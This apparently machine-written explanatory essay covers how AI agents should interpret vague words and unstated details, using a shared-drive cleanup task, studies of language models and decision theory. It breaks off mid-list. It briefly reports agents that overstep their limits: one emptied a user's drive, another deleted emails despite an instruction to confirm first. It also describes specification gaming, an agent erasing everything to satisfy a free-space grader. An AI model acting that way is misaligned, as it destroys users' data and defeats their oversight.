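# How AI systems should handle vague words and missing details in the tasks they are given

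## Vague words, missing details and the ways a model can respond

People instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which leaves much unspecified. An instruction may contain a word without an exact boundary, such as "old" or "reasonable", or omit a detail that the result depends on. The system has to settle these points before it can finish the work, and how it settles them determines whether the person gets what they wanted. Philosophers and linguists studied vague and incomplete language long before AI systems existed. It became a practical problem once companies began to sell systems that act on files, accounts and computer code as well as answer questions.

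Suppose an office manager gives such a system access to her company's storage and writes: "Delete the old files on the shared drive so that there is enough free space." A colleague of many years could probably carry this out. Yet the sentence leaves at least five things open:

- How old a file has to be. One year, three years and ten years are all defensible cut-offs.
- How much space is enough. The manager may need room for tonight's backup or for two more years of work.
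- Whose files count. Many people keep work on a shared drive, and the manager may have authority over only some of it.
- Where age starts. A budget template that somebody created in 2017 and opens every Monday is old by its creation date and new by its last use.
- Whether deletion is permanent. The system can move files to a recycle bin or erase them for good. On many computers the files in the bin go on taking up space until someone empties it, so the safer reading may defeat the purpose of the task.

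An interpretation, or reading, of the task is one way of settling all these points. One reading is to permanently erase every file of the manager's own department that nobody has opened for three years, until 200 gigabytes are free. Three cut-offs, three kinds of date (creation, last change, last opening), two answers about whose files count and two about permanence give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 readings, even before "enough" is given a number. Many of the differences between these readings may not affect the result. If the drive holds nothing between one and ten years old, for example, all three cut-offs select the same files. A task is underspecified when its wording and context allow two or more readings that lead to different results. A choice between readings is material when it would change the result enough for the task-giver to care. The task-giver is the person or organisation whose purpose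 the task serves.

The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, illustrates a misunderstood task with an assistant that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when asked to "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025).

### Vagueness, ambiguity and omission

"Old" is a vague word. By the usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in *Vagueness*, borderline cases are what make a word vague. A file that nobody has touched since 2009 is old and one from this morning is not, but a file from twenty months ago could go either way, and examining it more closely would not settle the question. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, describes the paradox that follows. A million grains of sand make a heap, and because "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Repeating that step often enough leads to the conclusion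 that a single grain is a heap. By the same argument, if a ten-year-old file is old and one day never makes the difference, then yesterday's file is old too. A person can ignore this paradox, but a deletion command needs a cut-off, so somebody has to choose one.

The manager may not have a figure for "old" in mind either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* notes that people disagree with each other, and are inconsistent with themselves, about whether an elevator counts as a vehicle. If asked what she means, the manager may well make up a figure on the spot.

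An ambiguous word or phrase, unlike a vague one, has several distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts "bat", which is ambiguous but not vague, with "bald", which looks vague but not ambiguous. "Old" is both vague and ambiguous. It can mean "of great age", as in an old tree, or "former", as in an old address. If the manager's team has just replaced all its documents with new versions, "the old files" may be the ones that were replaced, even if some are only a week old, and no cut-off in days would capture that meaning.

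Omission means that the task-giver has said nothing about a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. A customer would be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant but not at a butcher's shop. The words mean the same in both places, and the listener infers the missing detail from the setting. A hidden parameter is a detail that the task never mentions but whose value changes the result. Permanence and ownership are both hidden parameters in the file task.

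The starting date for a file's age is also a hidden parameter. Age has to be counted from some date, and the instruction doesn't give one. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a paper on underspecified questions, describes this kind of gap as a missing component, meaning that an expression lacks something readers would expect to go with it. A computer keeps three dates for a file, so the possible starting dates can be listed, unlike the acceptable meanings of "old" in days.

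A single phrase can contain several of these gaps because they have separate sources. Vagueness and ambiguity come from the words used, while omission is missing information. In "the old files", "old" has no sharp boundary and could refer to when the files were created or when they were last used. The phrase also gives no starting date. If a manager adds "I mean three years", that sets the boundary but leaves the other two gaps open.

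Missing details are also harder to notice than ambiguous wording. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording. Missing information leaves no trace, and a system can give a confident answer by filling in values without asking. In the manager's sentence, anyone can see the word "old" and ask what it means, but no word refers to the recycle bin.

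She also can't be relied on to spot the omission, because people often don't know which details a task requires. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that junior researchers had put to AI research tools with the versions they arrived at later. It sorted the missing details into scope (a period, a place, a population), terminology (the exact technical word) and preferences about the answer (such as criteria for a comparison). In the file task, the question of whose files count is a matter of scope.

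Writers use "vagueness", "ambiguity" and "underspecification" differently. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, lists vagueness among the things people confuse with ambiguity, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. In AI research, *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks, uses "underspecification" only for requests that nobody can complete because they lack critical information, and "ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings. The manager's instruction does not fit this division well. It lacks important information, but the danger is that a system can still complete it by picking a reading. The wider definition given earlier, two or more readings with different results, covers vague words, ambiguous words and omissions.

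### The possible responses

The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text they receive. A model can respond to an underspecified task in five basic ways.

| Response | In the file task | Cost to the task-giver |
|---|---|---|
| Silent choice | The model erases everything that nobody has opened for three years and reports that it has finished. | She cannot see that there was a choice, so she discovers a wrong guess late or never. |
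| Stated assumption | The model does the same and adds that it took "old" to mean three years since last opening. | She has to read the report and, if the guess was wrong, repair the damage where repair is still possible. |
| Clarifying question | The model asks which cut-off and which date she wants before it touches anything. | She has to stop and answer, and the work waits until she does. |
| Several versions | The model draws up two lists of files for deletion, one by creation date and one by last opening. | She has to compare the results and pays for work that she will throw away. |
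| Uncontroversial part first | The model deletes only the files that are old on every plausible reading and leaves the rest. | She gets an unfinished job and has to come back to it. |

Before doing any of these, a model should try to understand what the user means. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, says that requests should be read neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Reading requests sensibly resolves many ambiguities without the model needing to mention them.

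Delivering several versions works well when the model can easily produce more than one. In an example from Anthropic, a business has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and never thought of French speakers, or it may have wanted English regardless of the customer's language. Claude might reply formally in both languages. A model asked to delete files from a drive can't do it two ways and let the manager pick, but it can prepare two lists of files and delete nothing until she has chosen.

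A model can start with the part of a task that every reading of the request includes, but how much this achieves depends on how far the readings overlap. Suppose the manager's own folder contains 300 gigabytes of installation files from 2011 that nobody has opened since. They are hers, and they are old whichever date and cut-off the model uses. If moving them off the drive frees enough space, the model doesn't need to ask its remaining questions, because she only wanted the space. If it doesn't, the model can still ask about the fewer files that remain.

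A model can also combine these responses in other ways. It can ask about permanence, where a mistake would be serious, and state an assumption about the cut-off. It can announce its reading before acting, so that the manager can object, or afterwards, when she gets only a record. Disclosure means telling the task-giver which material choices the model made and how it made them. It is limited to material choices because a report that went through all 36 readings would make it hard for the manager to find the two or three points she would want to correct.

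### Models, agents and training

A chatbot is a language model that replies to a user's messages, and the user decides what to do with each reply. An agent is a language model that can also act, using tools such as a web search or the ability to run commands on a computer. For the file task, the model might first write a command that lists the contents of the drive. Software around the model runs the command and adds the list to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. This loop continues until the model reports that the job is complete. The research agents that Wen and colleagues examine work in this way, searching, reading the results and searching again before they write a report.

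Developers often shape a model's habits through further training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. People cannot score millions of attempts, so developers use a program called an automatic grader. The grader can be a fixed check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, or another language model that judges the work against a list of criteria. Wen and colleagues use the second kind for long research reports, which have no single correct answer.

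Another difficulty in training a model to ask questions is that someone has to answer them. Researchers usually use a simulated user, a language model that plays the task-giver and is given the missing information.

Training does not encourage an agent to meet requirements that the grader leaves out. If the grader for the file task measured only free space, it would give full marks to an agent that erased the entire drive. This is an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording or scoring of a task while missing its purpose.

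### Why long tasks raise the stakes

When a chatbot misreads a question, the user sees the wrong answer within seconds and can rephrase, so a wrong guess wastes only about a minute. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a collection of the company's standing instructions for its chatbot, Claude, advises it to do its best with a query, even an ambiguous one, before asking for clarification.

Agents that work for hours often complete tens to hundreds of actions in a row with little supervision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) argues that every further action under a wrong assumption wastes more computation and raises the risk of an irreversible error. If the agent on the shared drive decides at its first step to measure a file's age from its creation, that mistake affects the list of files, the deletions and the summary the agent sends to the whole office. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*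 makes a similar point about long conversations, where an early assumption affects every later turn and is noticed only in the final answer, if at all.

Agents also change things outside the conversation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, includes a report of an agent that tried to clear one project's temporary files and emptied a user's whole D: drive. Its command skipped the confirmation prompt and the Recycle Bin. An error in a file path caused the deletion, so clearer instructions would not have prevented it. But an agent that misread "delete" could run a similar command, and the files would be just as hard to recover.

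Asking is also harder because the person who gave the task has often gone away. Thariq, an engineer on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News in July 2026 that users had complained about the agent's questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Another participant described leaving a project to run for hours and returning to find that Claude had stopped near the beginning to ask something. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains of the opposite fault, an agent that goes off in directions he never approved. He quotes a passage that the agent reported as part of its standing instructions, according to which the user is not watching and cannot answer during a task. This is second-hand evidence of what the instructions contain, but it fits Thariq's account of the problem.

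During a long job, even a stated preference can become a missing detail, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and earlier parts may drop out. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted her emails, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports her account that she had first tried the agent on a small dummy inbox, and that the real one was so large that the agent lost her instruction.

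## How a vague word or missing detail gets a value

An agent choosing a cut-off for "the old files" has the word "old" to guide it, but the manager said nothing about permanence. Linguists have a fairly precise account of how listeners decide what vague words mean, and experiments on language models have found some of the same patterns, along with some odd differences.

### Thresholds and comparison classes

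Many linguists hold that "x is old" is true when the age of x exceeds some threshold, written θ (theta), and that the meaning of "old" does not specify θ. "Tall", "large" and "expensive" work the same way on other scales. *Fixing free parameters*, a tutorial chapter on vagueness, contrasts "expensive for a sweater" with "expensive for a laptop". The things a listener compares x with, such as other sweaters or other laptops, are its comparison class. When Lassiter and Goodman asked people what prices they expected, the most likely price for a laptop was about seventeen times that for a sweater, so a very expensive sweater can cost less than a cheap laptop.

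A file from the first week is old on a drive the company set up eighteen months ago, but a five-year-old file is recent in a law firm's archive of contracts from the 1990s. One drive can also hold several comparison classes. A five-year-old lease may still be in force when a five-year-old lunch menu is long out of date, so an agent that applies a single cut-off to both has made a choice the manager may not agree with.

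Listeners can sometimes infer the comparison class too. The tutorial describes a model by Tessler and colleagues in which a listener learns that John is a gymnast and that he is tall. In the model, only about 2% of gymnasts reach the average height of the whole population. A gymnast who is tall by general standards would be very rare, so the listener concludes that the speaker probably means tall for a gymnast. If John plays basketball instead, "tall for a person" is the better guess. By the same reasoning, "the old log files" probably means old for log files, which many systems replace within weeks.

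### Inferring the threshold

Lassiter and Goodman treat θ as something a listener works out by asking why the speaker chose the word. Their account has three steps:

1. A literal listener knows how common each age is. Given the word "old" and a value of θ, this listener rules out every age below θ and keeps the others in their original proportions.
2. A speaker who knows the age of a file decides whether to call it "old" or say nothing. The word is worth saying if it would help the literal listener guess the age, but speaking takes a little effort.
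3. A pragmatic listener hears "old" and works backwards to the ages and thresholds that would have made the speaker say it.

In symbols, the speaker's choice of an utterance u for a file of age s is

S₁(u | s, θ) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u, θ) − C(u)])

L₀ is the probability that the literal listener gives to the true age, C is the effort of speaking, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the better option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible something was beforehand by how well it explains what happened:

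L₁(s, θ | "old") ∝ P(s) · P(θ) · S₁("old" | s, θ)

Suppose 40% of the files on the drive are one year old, 30% are three years old, 20% are five and 10% are ten. The threshold for "old" could be any of these four ages, all equally likely at first, and a file exactly at the threshold counts as old. The tutorial sets α to 2 and the cost of speaking to 1. With those settings, the speaker calls a qualifying file "old" with probability 1 / (1 + e²g²), where g is the share of files that reach the threshold and e² is about 7.39.

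For a threshold of five years, g is 0.3, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 7.39 × 0.09) = 0.60. Since 30% of files qualify, this threshold gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. The weights for all four thresholds add up to 0.56, so this one has 0.18 / 0.56 = 32% of the total weight.

| Threshold θ | Share of files that qualify | Chance that the speaker says "old" of a qualifying file | Probability of θ after hearing "old" |
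|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 0.12 | 21% |
| 3 years | 60% | 0.27 | 29% |
| 5 years | 30% | 0.60 | 32% |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.93 | 17% |

A one-year threshold is unlikely because every file would qualify, so the listener would learn nothing from the word. A ten-year threshold would make the word very informative, but few files would qualify. The most likely values are in between, and none is clearly the most likely. Adding up the last column gives a probability of about 51% that a three-year-old file counts as old, and about 83% for a five-year-old file. This is a sensible way to describe a borderline case, and it also weakens the paradox of the heap, since "old" can become slightly less likely to apply as a file gets slightly younger, with no day on which it suddenly stops applying.

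The cut-off for "old" should depend on the ages of the files on the drive. If the proportions are reversed, as they might be on an archive, so that 40% of the files are ten years old and only 10% are one year old, the most likely threshold rises to ten years and a three-year-old file has a 43% chance of counting as old.

The likeliest threshold also changes with settings that nobody can observe directly. Doubling the cost of speaking on the original drive moves it from five years to ten. So the account explains why "old" depends on its surroundings, but an agent can't use it to find the right number of years. The account was also designed for a speaker who describes a thing to someone who doesn't know its age. The agent can read every file's age from the drive, but it doesn't know which files the manager would be content to lose. Nothing in the formula makes the agent more cautious when deleting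 a file by mistake does more harm than keeping one by mistake.

### Enough

"Enough" and "sufficient" also have thresholds, but these depend on the purpose. If tonight's backup is 200 gigabytes, then 190 gigabytes of space is too little. Once the agent knows the purpose, it can often measure the threshold, so "What do you need the space for?" may be a better question than "How many gigabytes do you want?" The manager probably knows the answer to the first and might have to guess at the second.

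The purpose can also leave details open. If the drive has to last two more years, the agent needs to estimate how fast it fills and allow some margin for months when it fills faster than usual. "Enough" sets only a minimum, so an agent that ignored the value of the files would have no reason to stop deleting them.

The purpose in the manager's sentence helps settle the other vague word, "old". Suppose she needs 200 gigabytes, and deleting everything aged five years or more would free 90, while a three-year cut-off would free 240. The two higher thresholds in the table would then free too little space. Of the remaining two, three years has a probability of 58% and one year 42%. If even a one-year cut-off freed only 150 gigabytes, the two halves of her sentence would conflict. An agent could reach 200 by counting last month's files as old, but hardly anyone would use the word that way.

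### Reasonable

"Reasonable" seems more a matter of opinion than "enough" does, and legal theorists have long disagreed about whether it refers to what people usually do or what they ought to do. In the first experiment in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018), 48 people gave the reasonable amount of twenty things, such as the calories a person eats in a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with other people's earlier answers about the average and ideal amounts. The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 things, when about a third would by chance. Among 59 people who imagined they were on a jury, it fell between them for 18 of the 20.

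A third experiment asked 217 people about thirteen amounts that come up in legal disputes. For eleven of them, the figure people judged reasonable fell between the average and the ideal. For the delay before a criminal trial, for example, people put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the legally reasonable figure at 10. But this experiment is weaker evidence than the others that people combine averages and ideals, because when people judged the amounts without the jury instructions, their ideals alone predicted the answers almost as well as ideals and averages together.

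The pattern holds fairly well outside the United States. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) put 33 such questions to 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of the countries, the median reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India this was true for only 30%. Counting ties is generous, because an answer equal to the average is little evidence that people mix the average with the ideal. Without ties, the share stayed above half in most countries but fell to 48.5% in Lithuania and to zero in India. The Indian answers were unusual in other ways too. For example, the typical respondent gave a higher figure for the ideal share of bullied schoolchildren than for the average share, which suggests that some people misread the questions.

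The amounts varied widely between countries. A reasonable notice period before a landlord enters a flat was 48 hours in Germany and 24 in the United States. A reasonable number of loud events a year at a sports field near houses was 20 in Italy, 10 in the United States and 6 in Poland. The researchers recruited people differently in each country and worked in several languages, so these gaps may not reflect national attitudes. But they do show that a model can't use one figure for "reasonable" everywhere.

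A reasonable amount doesn't fall at a fixed point between the average and the ideal. In Tobia's data, the reasonable trial delay lies 70% of the way from the average to the ideal, while the reasonable number of vegetable servings a month lies only about 35% of the way (the average is 34, the reasonable figure 46 and the ideal 68). Someone who asks an agent to keep files for "a reasonable time" has given it a range, from the usual practice of similar offices to good practice.

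Some task-givers don't use a vague word in its ordinary sense. An economist who asks for "reasonable precautions", for example, may mean precautions that are worth their cost. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment by Jaeger in which 99 Americans judged whether people had been negligent. The participants' answers depended on whether most others would have taken a precaution, not on whether it was worth its cost. But when Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all of them judged by cost and benefit alone. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes from the evidence so far that the ordinary notion of reasonableness is neither a cost-benefit test nor a demanding moral standard.

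### Sufficiently small

In mathematics, "sufficiently small" has a precise meaning. "The claim P(ε) holds for sufficiently small ε" means that some number δ > 0 exists such that P(ε) is true whenever 0 < ε < δ. (ε and δ are the Greek letters epsilon and delta, which mathematicians often use for small quantities.) The number δ may be 0.1 or one trillionth, and a proof can show that it exists without giving its value.

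The difficulty is in what δ may depend on. Take the claim that nε < 1, where n is a positive whole number. There are two ways to combine "for every n" with "for sufficiently small ε":

- For every n there is a δ > 0 such that nε < 1 whenever 0 < ε < δ. This is true. Choose δ = 1/n.
- There is a δ > 0 such that nε < 1 for every n, whenever 0 < ε < δ. This is false. However small ε is, a whole number larger than 1/ε breaks the inequality.

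The first version lets δ change with n and is trivially true, while the second requires one δ that works for all n and is false. In ordinary prose, a mathematician might write "nε < 1 for all n and sufficiently small ε", which could mean either because it doesn't specify the order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is").

This is also why mathematicians can use the phrase so freely in proofs. If one step requires ε to be below 0.1 and another requires it to be below 0.05, keeping ε below 0.05 satisfies both. This works for any finite number of steps. It can fail with infinitely many, because no positive number is below all of the limits 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

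So when an AI system meets "sufficiently small" in a theorem, it should find out what the small quantity may depend on, rather than pick a value or ask for one. A solver that assumes the convenient order may prove an easier statement than the one intended, a problem that came up with Erdős problem 728 in number theory. In an engineering task, however, "Run the simulation with a sufficiently small time step" calls for a number. As with free space, the number depends on the purpose, since the step has to keep the error within what the engineer can tolerate.

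### How much people differ

People apply vague words differently even when they are looking at the same thing. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) showed 203 native English speakers photographs of between 2 and 100 objects and asked them to rate on a sliding scale how accurate statements such as "There are a lot of apples in the image" were. Each person rated 100 statements. As the number of objects rose, ratings went up for "many" and "a lot of" and down for "few" and "a few". The objects' size in real life and the area they took up in the picture also had small effects.

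A statistical model that included all of this, along with each person's general tendency to rate high or low, explained only 50.3% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest must come from carelessness with the slider. But the ratings depended far more on who was judging than on the kind of object pictured (a variance of 0.042 between people against 0.002 between kinds of object). Wong and colleagues also cite research that finds surprisingly little misunderstanding over such words in conversation. That is plausible, because a listener who hears that many people came to a party rarely needs the number, but an agent that has to delete "a few" large files does need one.

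Differences in how people read a word are easier to see with probability words, because researchers can ask for a percentage. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses an older summary of twenty studies that puts the average at about 37%. The paper adds that the answers fall into two groups, one near 0% and one near 50%. Some people apparently take the word to mean "it could conceivably happen" and others "it may well happen", so the average is a reading that few people have.

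The probability people infer from a word such as "possible" depends partly on the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, they infer a higher probability when the event is common and, among equally common events, when the consequences are more serious. "It is possible that someone still needs these files" may therefore suggest a higher probability if the files are contracts than if they are lunch menus.

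### The numbers that models give

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to turn eleven probability words into numbers from 0 to 100. The models generally put the words in the same order as people do. They agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the rest. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people put at 37. The models also disagreed with one another most on this word.

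The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" might logically be expected to add up to 100. People's numbers added up to 85, and the models' to about 96. Asking a model to explain its answer made its numbers more consistent from one attempt to the next, but increased the differences between models. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore change what "unlikely" means in its automated reports without noticing.

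A model can also give sensible numbers when asked about a word and still use the word differently in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected average human values for 115 expressions of uncertainty and checked whether they fitted the words that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 attached to their answers. If a model uses "almost certain" as people do, answers with that label should be right more often than answers marked "possible". The human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers' solution is to give each word a separate value for each model, fitted to how often that model is right when it uses the word. Both models are now well behind the best ones, but the finding is a reason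 for caution when an agent reports that the manager "probably" meant three years.

With pictures, the results depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Wong and colleagues showed photographs to five models and measured the probability each assigned to descriptions containing "few", "many" and similar words. For two of the five, these probabilities followed human ratings moderately well, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.54 for "many" and "a lot of" (1 would be perfect agreement) and lower ones for "some". Two others hardly distinguished between the words. For most models, the results changed and the resemblance to people disappeared when the prompt was a general request to describe the image instead of a question about the amount of objects. These models were small by today's standards, so the correlations are weak evidence about current ones. The sensitivity to phrasing is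 more interesting, because it means a single test can't establish how a model interprets "many".

### When the word becomes an action

An agent must also act on the number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) studied this by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, control how a group of architects divided its time between three tasks. Tabach told the model to have them spend "slightly", "moderately" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and the model set the new percentage with a software tool. Tabach tried ten such words, repeated every instruction thirty times, and ran the whole experiment at two levels of randomness in the model's output, for a total of 6,620 runs.

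In the first part, the instruction didn't mention how much time the architects were already spending on innovation. At the lower level of randomness, the ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% every time. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as advice to be moderate. "Drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. More randomness made the answers vary more but still didn't distinguish the weaker words from each other.

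These instructions combined a vague word with a hidden parameter. "Slightly more" means an increase from some starting point, which the model didn't have. The model chose a level instead of asking for the starting point, and that level may have had little to do with "slightly". Tabach never tested the instruction without a word like "slightly", so 50% may be this model's response to every weak request for more.

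In the second part, the model was also told the starting point, and overall the starting point mattered far more than the word. Grouping the results by starting point explained 78% of the variation in the ranking of the outputs, while grouping them by word explained 8%. These figures come from separate tests, so they can't be added together. When innovation started at 25% or less, however, the word mattered more, explaining 65% of the variation compared with 13% for the starting point. When it started between 32% and 75%, the word explained 7% and the starting point 88%. At a starting point of 75%, all ten words led to the same result, 80%.

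Some of this is sensible, since there is less room to increase something that already takes up most of the time, but the model's behaviour near the limit is harder to defend. With innovation at 89%, the model made small increases for the weaker words. For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it changed nothing in any of the thirty runs, and usually explained that the three percentages had to add up to 100. It also changed nothing for "dramatically" in 29 of 30 runs. But for "drastically", which most people would take as nearly the same word, it increased the percentage in 28 of 30 runs, typically to about 91%.

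The study covers one model, one invented workplace and only requests for an increase. Tabach ranked the ten words himself, with no human baseline, and people might also fail to separate "slightly" from "mildly". When the instruction gave an exact percentage, the model produced that percentage, so a user who cares about the difference between "somewhat" and "slightly" would do better to give a number.

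### Details that nobody mentioned

For a detail the manager never mentioned, such as the recycle bin, the agent has only its expectations about what people like her usually want. Her silence can still be weak evidence that she wants the usual thing, because people tend to mention unusual wishes. Suppose 80% of managers want deleted files to be recoverable and 20% want them permanently deleted, and that 10% of the first group and half of the second would say so. If the manager says nothing, the agent should raise its estimate that she wants the files to be recoverable from 80% to 88%, because (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88.

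This reasoning assumes that she thought about the recycle bin. People often overlook details that a task turns out to need, and if she overlooked this one, her silence isn't evidence either way and the estimate stays at 80%.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill such gaps as people would like. For each of three kinds of work (explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they drew up twenty requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each set of instructions stated only ten of the twenty. A script or another language model then checked the results against all twenty. On a sample, the language model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

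The models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements in at least 98% of their answers. The figure was highest, at 70.7%, for format requirements such as opening with a summary. These conventions are widespread, and developers have probably trained most models to follow them. The figure was only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions. That is a problem for the file task, where many important requirements are conditional. For example, an agent should skip a file if a colleague has it open, or keep it if the company is in a legal dispute. A manager thinking about disk space is unlikely to list such cases.

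A language model proposed the requirements, and each one stayed on the list if at least one of three human judges considered it important. So 41.1% is how often models matched a plausible list, not how often they satisfied a particular person. The three models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini) are also old by now. The strongest, o3-mini, guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, and later models may well do better.

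The guesses were also unstable. When the researchers changed which other requirements the instructions stated, performance on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as on a stated one. Model updates had a similar effect. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the instructions didn't ask for that. Across all the updates studied, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A manager whose agent has always moved files to the recycle bin could assume that "delete" will always mean that, and find out after an update that it doesn't.

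Writing everything down doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as the instructions grew longer, with the largest drop in the smaller model. Stating only the requirements that a model didn't already meet by default improved performance by 4.8% on average and could cut the length of the instructions by 43%. But somebody first has to find out which requirements those are, and check again whenever the model changes.

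## Weighing a guess, a stated assumption and a question

An agent that thinks a three-year cut-off has a 58% chance of being right still has to decide whether to use it silently, use it and say so, or ask the manager. A 58% chance is good enough if the manager can restore a deleted file in a minute, but far too low if the file is gone for good. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, takes into account the chance of a mistake, the harm it would do, and the time and effort needed to find out first.

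### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to put a price on information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example was a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. To use invented figures, suppose the work would cost the company $5 million and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be $6 million or $10 million. A bid just under $6 million always wins and earns about $1 million. A bid just under $10 million wins half the time and earns about $2.5 million on average. If the company knew the rival bid, it would earn about $1 million in half the cases and $5 million in the other half, or $3 million on average. It should pay up to $500,000 to learn the rival bid.

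Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this calculation to questions that a language model might ask. If V is the expected value of the best action given what the agent currently believes, then

value of a question = Σ P(answer) · V(after that answer) − V(now)

where Σ means adding up over all possible answers. The agent asks only if this value exceeds the cost to the user. The language model supplies the ingredients itself. It lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, imagines the answers to a question and estimates the probabilities again after each one.

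Suppose the agent thinks it 80% likely that the manager counts a file's age from when it was last opened and 20% likely that she counts from when it was created. A wrong guess would waste 20 minutes of her time. If the agent acts on the likelier meaning without asking, her expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. A clear answer would save her those 4 minutes, so the agent shouldn't ask if the interruption would take 8.

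However uncertain an agent is, it has no reason to ask a question if the answer wouldn't change its action. The agent may not know whether she means one year or ten, but if the drive holds no files between those ages, it doesn't need to find out. A rule that aims only to reduce uncertainty would have it ask anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions from a simulated user. With GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

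In a second test, an agent had to cook for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The value-of-information method satisfied about half of the preferences, almost the same share as an agent that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so the method skipped most questions because their answers had little expected value.

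### Thresholds for acting and asking

In the 1990s, Microsoft researchers built LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It had to guess whether the user wanted this. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treats the guess as a choice between acting (A) and not acting (¬A) when the user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G). Each of the four combinations has a utility u, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are

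acting: p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

not acting: p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

Acting becomes the better choice above the probability at which the two are equal, which Horvitz calls p*. Solving for it gives

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here harm is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), what the user loses from an unwanted action, and benefit is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), what the user gains from a wanted one. In an invented example, the utility is 1 for a wanted action, 0 for an unwanted one, 0.4 for failing to act when the user wanted it and 0.8 for correctly not acting. The harm is then 0.8, the benefit is 0.6 and p* is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

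Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the user. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but a little worse than a wanted one, because the user has to reply. If asking has a utility of 0.8 when the user has the goal and 0.6 otherwise, the program should do nothing when the probability that the user has the goal is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 75%, and act without asking when it is above 75%.

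These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises p*, while a user in a hurry loses more from inaction, which lowers it. If both of the utilities of asking in the example fell by more than about 0.14, perhaps because the user was giving a presentation, asking would not be the best choice at any probability.

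### A rule for three responses

The manager has already said that she wants files deleted, so doing nothing isn't much of an option. That leaves a silent choice, a stated assumption and a question. A rough comparison needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the guess is right.
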